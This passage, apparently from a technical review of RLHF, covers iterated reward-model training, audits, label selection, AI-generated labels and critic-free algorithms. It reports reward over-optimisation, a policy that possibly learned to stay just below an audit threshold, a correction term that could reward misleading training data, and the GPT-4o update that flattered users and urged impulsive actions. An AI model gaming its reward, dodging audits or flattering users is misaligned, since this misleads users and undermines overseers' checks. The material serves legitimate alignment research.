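Keeping the old reward models might preserve information from earlier feedback without retraining on all the data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or weights did not clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or minimum score helped much more, and by the fourth round it worked almost as well as pooling the data.

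These results may not carry over to ordinary ensembles, whose members usually train on the same comparisons. Here each member trained on responses from a different policy, so an older member may have trained on few responses like the current policy's. Combining scores also requires running up to four reward models on every response, whereas pooling the comparisons requires only one.

#### Where to restart the policy

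Starting from the supervised model in every round was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model, using the same method of sampling comparisons, improved in every round.

A corrected reward model should in theory rescue an over-optimised policy, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy produces. In the three-response example, suppose the policy that writes C 59% of the time becomes the new reference and C's score is corrected. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy then writes the good response B 93% of the time. But if the starting policy's outputs had become so uniform that it wrote B once in 10,000 responses, a batch of 500 would usually contain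 none. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failed recovery to this loss of variety.

Their compromise was to start each round from a weighted average of the latest policy's weights and the weights that policy had started from. Average results improved steadily each round, especially with the larger reward model, but runs that had badly over-optimised still did not recover. Wolf and colleagues think this method could eventually catch up with restarting from the supervised model, because restarting limits how much progress can build up between rounds, but four rounds were too few to test this.

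#### How much each round adds

The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed in every round, but gains were small after the third. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every option Wolf and colleagues tried. They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors on the few responses with very high scores. The distributions became more alike as the policy's responses approached those in the reward model's training data, then diverged as the policy moved past them. Each round therefore extends the range of responses that the reward model scores reliably, but the next policy can still move outside it.

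Collecting feedback again would be harder with people than with the simulated labeller, because people's standards may change between rounds. The models were also very small, so the finding that gains fade after three rounds may not hold for large systems.

### Whether the cycle converges

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that the cycle can settle on bad responses even after many rounds. The policy moves to responses that the reward model overrates. New labels correct those scores, but by then the policy is already moving towards other overrated responses. The policy also determines which responses enter the reward model's training data, so its exploitation of the reward model's errors affects later reward models.

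They analyse this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first, and the reward model responds by fitting the data that the policy produced. A policy that took this response into account would maximise

r(x,y) + g·I(x,y)

where I(x,y) is the estimated change in the reward model's parameters if response y gets more weight in the training data, and g is the direction of parameter change that most increases the average score of the policy's responses. Their product measures how much training the reward model on y would raise those scores. Standard iterated RLHF leaves this term out, and Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure "alignment collapse".

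#### Correcting for the policy's influence

Their method, foresighted policy optimisation, adds the missing term back. The exact term takes too much computation for a large model, so they use a simpler version that considers only how training on a response changes that response's own score. If the reward model learns from direct ratings, the correction is

−γ·(r − U)·‖∇r‖²

Here U is the response's true value, ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive its score is to the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the correction's strength. If a response scores 3 but has a true value of −1, with ‖∇r‖² = 0.5 and γ = 1, the correction is −2 and the policy receives a reward of 1. The correction is positive when a response scores below its true value.

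The simplified correction clearly favours accurate scores, but it is less clear that the exact term does. The exact term rewards any response that would lead the reward model to score the policy's responses higher in future, so it could also encourage the policy to produce misleading training data. Good results with the simplified correction therefore don't show that a policy following the exact objective would be safe.

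Developers normally don't know U, so the practical version estimates the error from two successive reward models. In the direct-rating case, if retraining lowers a response's score from 3.0 to 2.6, the method treats the 0.4 drop as a sign that the reward model overrates the response, and penalises the response. The method needs no extra labels when choosing responses, but it can't detect an error that neither reward model's training data revealed.

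#### How general the failure is

The theory assumes that the reward model has one best set of parameters for any given data and that training reaches it in each round. Specifically, it assumes the model's loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition. Gauthier and colleagues found that it failed at all 81 points they checked in one of their small experiments. Even so, the simplified correction usually pointed in nearly the same direction as one calculated with the full curvature.

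In that experiment, the policy chose a point in ten-dimensional space, and true value was highest near one target. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. Under standard training, the policy moved towards the target and then drifted away. With the simplified correction, which used the true values, the policy reached the target.

Widening the reward model's layers to 256 units in the standard method also largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping all past samples let the policy approach the target even with the small network, although increasing the number of retained samples from 1 to 500 didn't reliably prevent collapse. In this setting, the collapse therefore depended on a reward model that was too small to represent the target or that lost evidence from earlier rounds, and it isn't an inevitable result of repeated training. The benefit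 of keeping all the data agrees with Wolf and colleagues' result for language models.

Gauthier and colleagues then ran 500 iterations with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight responses, the program selected one, and they trained the policy to reproduce it. A second Llama model of the same size acted as the labeller. They compared the resulting policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a 9-billion-parameter model as judge.

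| Version of the correction | Wins over standard method | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the simulated labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Uses successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The stronger version consults the labeller while selecting responses, so it uses information that the standard method doesn't have. The practical version beats the standard policy in 54.6% of the comparisons that weren't ties, or 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. This gain is small, and only the final layer of the reward model was trainable. It also doesn't establish that the standard policy had collapsed.

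### Updating the reward model without new human labels

Another option is to update the reward model at every training step using information from the policy itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which does this by giving the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing a response.

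At each step:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the program records its final-layer hidden states.
2. A small added module combines these states with the reward model's own representation of each response, and the output layer calculates a score.
3. The policy trains on the scores.
4. The program treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains the added module and the output layer on that pair. An extra term in the loss encourages larger gaps between scores.

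Most of the reward model stays frozen, so updating it takes little compute. The hidden states change as the policy changes, which gives the reward model current information about the policy. But the preference labels come from the reward model's own scores. If it wrongly ranks response C highest in the three-response example, step 4 labels C as preferred and reinforces the error. The method therefore relies on the initial reward model usually being right about the best and worst responses in a group.

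Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't use a critic. The table gives win rates in percent. The win rates for conversation come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a fixed reference model.

| Reward model | Conversation, Qwen2.5 3B | Conversation, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
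| Fixed | 26.0 | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| Trained beforehand on more labelled pairs | 27.4 | 32.2 | 67.3 |
| Output layer updated during training | 27.0 | 31.8 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 31.2 | 38.2 | 81.6 |

Updating only the output layer on the reward model's own choices helped a little in conversation but made summaries much worse, so frequent updates aren't enough by themselves. The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise lowered the Llama win rate to 26.4%. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out conversation comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy.

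R2M policies moved further from the reference and still received better ratings, while their conversation responses became shorter. That counts against the simple explanation that they exploited a preference for length. The tests show that a policy's hidden states contain useful information about response quality. But they don't compare R2M with collecting new human comparisons, or check whether it can correct an error that the initial reward model makes consistently. They therefore leave open whether this information can replace human feedback when the policy starts writing something new.

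### How often to check the policy

Labels take time and money, so developers have to decide whether to check the policy often with small batches or occasionally with large ones. Wang and colleagues studied a related question by keeping the reward model fixed and auditing a random share of responses during training. For each audited response, the policy received the gold reward instead of the proxy reward, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance.

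The experiments varied how often audits happened, but the audit probability times the fine's size stayed the same. The policy and reward model both came from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each run produced 307,200 responses over 600 steps. Two language models from a different family then compared the final policy's responses with those from the supervised model.

| Share of responses audited | Fine multiplier | Approximate number of audits | Win rate |
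|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 15,400 | about 70.8% |
| 5% | 0 | 15,400 | 68.0% |
| 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with mild fines worked better than rare audits with severe ones. Across the three conditions with fines, the win rate rose by about 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in audit frequency, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. One reason is that rare, severe fines make training noisy. At a 2% audit rate, a few fined responses could dominate an update, because the lowest advantage was −28.7, compared with −7.5 at a 20% rate.

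Increasing the audit rate from 5% to 20% takes about 46,000 extra audits and raises the win rate by less than one point. For a developer with a limited labelling budget, 5% looks like the better choice in this experiment.

Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only responses that the reward model scored much higher than a reward model from another family did. This gave the highest win rate of the partial audits, 73.1%, but the share of responses audited grew as the policy changed, reaching 8.2% instead of the planned 5%. The gain per audit was about the same as with 5% random audits. The policy may also have learned to stay just below the audit threshold, but the evidence was slight, and the difference from random audits was not statistically clear.

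These results can't directly set a schedule for iterated RLHF. An audit changes the reward for one response, while a new comparison can change the reward model's scores for many later responses. People also find it easier to compare two responses than to score one on the reward model's scale. Still, regular checks have an advantage in both cases because they limit how long the policy can train on a newly exploited error.

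How often to collect new comparisons depends on how quickly the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. In one run without audits, only 7% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward at step 50, so comparisons collected then would have revealed few exploited errors. By step 600, the share had risen to 39%. Gold reward stopped improving around step 370, so waiting until the end to collect comparisons meant more than 200 steps of training with no measured improvement.

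### What repeated feedback costs

The most visible drawback is delay. Developers have to generate responses, wait for labellers, check the labels and retrain the reward model before they can start training the next policy. If they keep training the current policy while they wait, it may no longer produce responses like the labelled ones by the time the new reward model is ready. Weekly rounds, as in Bai and colleagues' project, keep the data fairly current but require labellers to be available continuously.

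As the policy changes, old comparisons provide less information about its current behaviour, but they are usually worth keeping as evidence about the responses they cover. Changes in the labelling instructions or the group of labellers can also make old and new choices inconsistent. If the policy's outputs have become very similar, many new pairs will give labellers almost nothing to choose between. Choosing pairs more carefully or using machine labels can reduce human work, but the data still needs to be kept current.

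Training the reward model on all the data collected so far takes longer each round. With equal batches and a fresh reward model each time, four rounds require training on 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 batches, compared with 4 if each reward model uses only the newest data. For ten rounds, the totals are 55 and 10. Continuing to train the previous reward model could reduce the total, though Wolf and colleagues always started again from the same model.

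Restarting the policy usually wastes more compute. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, four rounds took 24,000 PPO steps, but only the last 6,000 trained the final policy. The other 18,000 were useful only for producing responses to label. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's largest PPO run took 60 petaflop/s-days. Five full rounds of that size would take 300, or about 8% of the compute for pretraining GPT-3.

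Continuing from the latest policy avoids this waste, but that policy may be unable to recover. Stopping the intermediate runs early would reduce both problems, since those policies only need enough training to reveal the reward model's next errors.

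## Choosing what to label and who labels it

Every round of new feedback needs more labels. Developers can spend less on them by asking people only about the pairs of outputs the reward model will learn most from, or by getting labels from a cheaper source, such as a language model or a product's users. Selecting pairs this way has saved a lot of labels in simulations, but it has done no better than random choice in tests with human labels. Using cheaper labellers does save money, but the reward model then learns their preferences, including the bad ones.

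### Uncertainty that a label can remove

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain because the model has trained on too little relevant data or because people are split. More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of people's choices.

An ensemble can help tell them apart. Suppose five reward models each predict the chance that a labeller will choose response A over response B.

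| Pair | Five predictions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of one answer | 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 52% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Two answers with different meanings | 5%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 95% | 50% | 0.145 |
| A good answer and a plainly bad one | 93%, 94%, 95%, 96%, 97% | 95% | 0.0002 |

An older rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%, so it can't distinguish the two wordings from the two meanings. Picking the pair with the highest variance does distinguish them.

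We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much we would learn from each label. If each of the five models starts with 20% of the weight and the labeller chooses A, the two models that favoured A go from 40% of the weight to 74% for the answers with different meanings. For the two wordings, no model's weight changes by more than 0.8 percentage points, because all five models had already predicted that the labeller was about equally likely to choose either one.

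*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) gives a real example in which a prompt asked whether a passage about water in food was positive or negative. Among sixteen responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

### No gain with human labels

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested a way of choosing which comparisons to label, using human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had already collected. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random, chose the one it scored as most informative and revealed its label. Gleave and Irving trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on 4,096 labels chosen this way.

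In tests over five seeds, uncertainty sampling, the variance rule, and a version of Thompson sampling all did no significantly better than random choice. This version of Thompson sampling picks one ensemble member at random and follows its scores.

To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human data and used it as a labeller whose exact probabilities they knew. They could then check whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where their predictions were most wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

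Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Only the output layer was initialized differently for each member, and each trained on a different random half of the data. In their view, fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also leaves the members little room to differ. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models vary more when they come from different pretraining runs, which fits this explanation.

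The test may also have been hard for any selection method. The methods could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, and a reward model of this size agreed with just 62% of held-out labels even when trained on all the data, which leaves little room for a better choice of 4,096 labels to make a visible difference.

### Tenfold savings with a simulated labeller

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, got a very different result. Their program did not choose among existing pairs. It generated 100 responses to each prompt with Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and picked two of them to compare. The best method was double Thompson sampling:

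1. Pick one of the ensemble's ten members at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Pick another member at random and take its highest-scoring response.
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 2 up to 30 times, then fall back on a random response.

Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth of the 30,000 labels that random pairs needed to reach the same quality. The variance rule did well early but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

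| | Gleave and Irving | Dwaracherla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | People | A reward model built on Gemini Pro |
| Choice at each step | 1 of 16 existing pairs | 2 of 100 new responses |
| Ensemble | Whole fine-tuned networks | Ten small heads on one frozen network |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate of the best of 100 responses |

Ten heads on one frozen network share even more than Gleave and Irving's reward models did, so a shared pretrained model can't fully explain the earlier failure. The measure of success probably matters a lot. Best-of-100 depends on ranking the top few responses correctly, and double Thompson sampling concentrates labels on those responses, whereas random pairs contain mostly mediocre ones. Even a method with no estimate of uncertainty beat random pairs by favouring responses that a single reward model scored highly.

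The labeller's choices also fit the learning program's assumptions, which people's choices may not. The labeller was noisy, giving the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, but its random choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula that the program assumed.

#### The 2026 successor

Asghari and colleagues, from the same group at Google DeepMind, extended the method to full RLHF with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They sampled sixteen responses to each prompt, chose the pair on which 100 small networks disagreed most for labeling, and updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a conventional run that used 200,000.

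Selection accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. The conventional run collected all its comparisons from the initial policy, while the new one always used the current policy, which helps for the reasons given in the previous section. Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to each training signal because performance otherwise collapsed partway through. A version with frequent updates and random pairs beat the conventional run, and selection improved it further.

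They also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match the conventional method with 1 billion. This projection extends the conventional run's curve to 5,000 times the data they had, so it is closer to a guess than a finding. The simulated labeller also judged the final policies, so any bias it had would have counted as a correct preference.

Saving labels this way requires more compute. At 100 responses per prompt, 3,000 selected comparisons require 300,000 responses, while 30,000 ordinary comparisons require only 60,000. The extra compute is worthwhile when an expert supplies each label, but may not be when a language model does.

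### Disagreement about which pairs to choose

Researchers disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) prefer pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. They draw responses from 30 open models, have a language model label the chosen pairs, and report results at least as good as those from standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels.

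There are statistical reasons to prefer near-ties and to prefer pairs with a large gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the chance of choosing A. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 when p is 95%, which favours near-ties. But the information is also proportional to the square of how much the two responses differ in the features the reward model uses, so a near-tie between two wordings of the same answer is worthless. Pairs with a large gap usually differ in many features, and their labels are less often wrong.

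*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of choosing pairs to label for online DPO, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are most varied, then the pairs with the largest gap in the scores implied by the policy's own probabilities. Across several machine judges, it gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long.

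Selection may have helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained to avoid harmful answers, with a safety reward model as judge, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs but did not fall with selected pairs. However, the standard deviation for random pairs was 15.9 points, so a few collapsed runs account for much of the gap. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which did not measure disagreement between reward models, so their result doesn't directly contradict the work at Google DeepMind.

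Selection also did badly in another test with human labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowdworkers' choices on simulated control tasks, and none of its methods did better with selected pairs than with random ones. According to the paper, this is probably because the crowdworkers had several conflicting preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. A developer who plans to pay people for labels therefore has little direct evidence that selection will save money, and should at least run a random sample alongside it.

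### Labels written by a language model

A language model can also do the comparing. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it to train an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. People supplied about ten written principles, the "constitution". The method has two stages:

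1. A helpful model answers prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. It then criticises its own answer according to a principle and rewrites it, sometimes several times. A pretrained model trains on the final versions.
2. The resulting model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle. These machine labels join a set of human labels for helpfulness, and one reward model trains on both.

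Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human labels for harmfulness. Some of the improvement probably came from asking a better question, not just from replacing human labelers. Anthropic's earlier human labels had rewarded evasive answers, and the crowdworkers who judged the new assistant were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The method still makes the question easier to change, because developers can rewrite a sentence instead of having people label the data again.

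Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, for the same pairs. They then trained a small policy against each, and people judged the results.

| Measure | Human labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the supervised model | 73% | 71% |
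| Helpful dialogue: wins over the supervised model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless responses | 76% | 88% |

Neither policy had a significant lead in head-to-head comparisons on the first two tasks. Machine labels still worked when the labeller was no larger than the policy. The policy trained on them wrote summaries that beat the supervised model's 68% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model. During training, a language model rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. With a small labeller, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the reward-model version 60% of the time. The ratings don't depend on comparisons of an older policy's responses, but the labeller has to process every response during training, and the policy can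 exploit the labeller's mistakes directly.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a human label cost $0.67, about 11 times as much as a machine label at $0.06. Labeling 100,000 comparisons would then cost $67,000 with humans or $6,000 with a machine. Both prices are now old, and the human one looks low for careful work. Gleave and Irving assume five minutes per comparison. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work, and $0.67 per label comes to about $8 an hour. An expert paid $40 an hour would cost $3.33 per label.

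Companies that buy human comparisons usually pay by contract. In a 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers often have to throw out much of the early batches while they and the supplier work out the instructions. Discarding a third of the labels raises the price of each usable one by half. Buyers also have to book some kinds of labeller weeks ahead, which makes it hard to collect comparisons when they are needed to train the policy.

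### How a labeller's bias reaches the reward model

Language models can prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found this especially in smaller models, so they had the model label every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If the model gives response A a 90% chance of being the better response when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, the label is 70% for A.

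Reversing the order doesn't correct a preference for a feature of the response itself, such as its length. Suppose that, for a certain kind of pair, people choose a concise answer over a padded one 65% of the time, while a machine labeller chooses it only 40% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on the human labels will score the concise answer 0.62 points higher than the padded one. A reward model trained on the machine labels will score it 0.41 points lower, so the policy will learn to pad its answers.

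Buying more machine labels makes the estimated share more precise but doesn't correct its bias. At Lee and colleagues' prices, $670 buys 1,000 human labels or about 11,000 machine labels. The standard error would be 1.5 percentage points with the human labels and 0.5 with the machine labels.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", though the bias is low only compared with that of machine labels. Lambert says people tend to judge a response by its opening, favour long or heavily formatted answers, and reward flattery. Machine labellers may also favour text from their own model family, which Afrin and Shihab mention as a reason not to treat a separate language model as an independent check.

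### Sending the hard cases to people

If machine labels are good enough for most pairs, people can label only the rest. According to Lambert, some projects send challenging examples to people and most of the data to a language model, including for some reasoning tasks. At Lee and colleagues' prices, having a language model label every pair and people relabel 10% would cost about $0.13 per pair, about a fifth of the price of human labels alone.

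The difficulty is deciding which cases are hard. A program can select pairs for which the labelling model's preference probability is near 50%, or for which its choice changes when the order of the answers is reversed. This finds pairs on which the model is uncertain but misses those it labels wrongly with high confidence, just as disagreement within an ensemble misses errors that all its members share. If the model strongly favours padded answers, for example, the program won't flag them as hard cases.

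Having people also label a random sample avoids this. If they label 500 pairs, for example, developers might find that the machine picks the longer answer in 60% of them and people in 45%, and can then adjust for the difference. The 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* cites work on combining many biased machine labels with a few good human ones, with guarantees that the method recovers people's preferences.

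Little experimental evidence supports mixing human and machine labels. Lee and colleagues found no improvement from adding machine labels to human ones, though they think other ways of combining them might do better. Constitutional AI divided the labeling between people and machines by subject, not difficulty, and did not test other divisions. Lambert advises beginners to try machine labels first and expects larger projects to add human ones eventually. The proportions used to train the latest commercial models are not public.

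### Ratings from users

A popular product can collect far more feedback than any labelling contract, at almost no cost per label, by letting users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two responses. But users decide for themselves when to rate, follow no instructions, and usually judge only whether a response pleased them at the time. They also nearly always rate responses to their own prompts. Lambert mentions a concern, which he credits to John Schulman, that the person who writes a prompt perhaps shouldn't compare the responses, because this may encourage sycophancy, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy.

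OpenAI ran into this problem on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

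Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift toward it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and an agreeable one 0.5, while the rating-based reward gives them 0 and 1. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4, the candid answer scores 1.0 in total and the agreeable one 0.9. At a weight of 0.6, the candid answer still scores 1.0, but the agreeable one scores 1.1. The gap is only 0.1 in each case, but at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by about 150. A modest change in the weights can reverse the policy's behaviour, even though the main reward still favours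 the candid answer.

OpenAI released the model after its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same signal as the new reward. If users rate agreeable answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test of whether users like it.

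OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the ratings caused the failure, because the company changed several things at once and published no experiment that removed only the rating-based reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

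More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because the problem was what they measured. Such ratings can still help find faults. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so developers could use thumbs-downs to choose which conversations to show trained labellers, without using the ratings to reward the policy.

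## Simplifying or replacing the reinforcement-learning step

Standard RLHF uses PPO to turn the labels into changes in the policy, but PPO can require four networks in memory, generates text throughout training, and is hard to tune. Alternatives that leave out the critic need more samples, those that leave out policy training need more computation per answer, and those that leave out the reward model need better comparison data.

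### Averaging several samples instead of training a critic

PPO compares each response's reward with the critic's prediction. A critic the size of a 7-billion-parameter policy takes about 112 GB of memory by the earlier estimate, and it needs training too. Instead of using a critic, the program can sample several responses to the same prompt from the policy and compare their rewards.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF hardly needs the rest of PPO either. PPO suits systems that start from random weights, where one large, noisy update can undo earlier learning. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are less erratic. To test this, they varied the setting that controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions rather than on the rewards that responses actually earned. Reward rose as PPO relied less on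 the critic. Removing the clip, and then the probability ratio it acts on, did not hurt performance.

What is left is close to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It treats a whole response as a single action and updates the policy in the direction

(R − b)·∇log π(y|x)

Here R is the reward after the KL penalty, and b is a baseline, which can be as simple as the average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses a better baseline. The policy writes k responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

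A_i = R_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clip but also replaces the critic with a group of responses. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. For a response that received 1, the other three rewards average 1/3, so its RLOO advantage is 2/3. The group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the same response's GRPO advantage is 1.

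| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.67, −0.67, −0.67, 0.67 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.007, −0.007, −0.007, 0.007 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the first row are then ±0.5, which is RLOO's result times a constant, (k−1)/k. Apart from that constant, the division is the only difference between the two formulas. It matters when rewards come from a learned model, which may score four equally good responses 0.01 apart by chance, rather than from an answer check that returns 0 or 1. As the last row shows, GRPO scales that noise up to a full-sized update, while RLOO's update stays very small.

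When all the rewards are equal, neither method learns anything, and the compute used to generate the responses is wasted. GRPO also originally divided each response's loss by its length, which *GRPO-λ* (2025) describes as a bias towards shorter responses. With an advantage of 1, each token gets a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.0025 in a 400-token answer. A long wrong answer likewise gets a lighter penalty per token than a short one, so the bias can also favour longer responses. A later version of GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length instead.

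#### What *Back to Basics* found

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods on two models from 2023, Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and Llama (7 billion). The table gives each policy's win rate against the datasets' own answers, as judged by GPT-4. It includes rejection-sampling fine-tuning and DPO, which the report covers below.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
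|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO came first in every column, but PPO did so badly on the Llama test that it may have been poorly tuned. Its replies averaged about 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four samples and 104 for DPO, and GPT-4 may well have marked such short replies down. On Pythia dialogue, RLOO with two samples beat RLOO with four by almost 4 points, which suggests that differences of a few points are mostly noise. The researchers also chose each online method's checkpoint by its score on the reward model used to train it, and they did not study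 over-optimisation. The results are good evidence that RLHF can work without a critic, but much weaker evidence about how RLOO compares with a well-tuned PPO.

### Paying for every answer or once in training

Best-of-n generates n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It needs no policy training, so training can't collapse, and developers can replace the reward model at any time. But every answer requires generating and scoring n responses.

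By a rough estimate, the extra compute for best-of-16 exceeds that of a whole PPO training run after about 100,000 questions. A research group might never ask that many, but a popular chatbot answers them very quickly. The estimate counts one pass through a network as one unit of compute and a training update as three, and it assumes all four networks are the same size. PPO then uses about ten units per response: one to generate it, one each for the reward model, reference policy and critic, and six to update the policy and critic. The audited training runs described earlier each generated 307,200 responses, which took about 3.1 million units. Best-of-16 uses 31 extra units per question (15 extra generations and 16 scorings), so it reaches that total after about 100,000 questions.

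Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves this extra sampling into training, so the trained model generates only one response per prompt. During training, the policy generates k responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy learns to reproduce it, as in supervised fine-tuning. Meta trained its early Llama 2 chat models this way.

The drawback of rejection sampling is that it discards most of the responses it generates. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, it trains the model to imitate one of the good responses and ignores the two bad ones, whereas RLOO makes the bad ones less likely. Averaged over the three columns above, RLOO with two samples won 61.3% of comparisons and rejection sampling with four won 59.5%. Rejection sampling also depends heavily on identifying the best response correctly. When Ahmadian and colleagues added strong random noise to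 the rewards, its reward fell much further than RLOO's.

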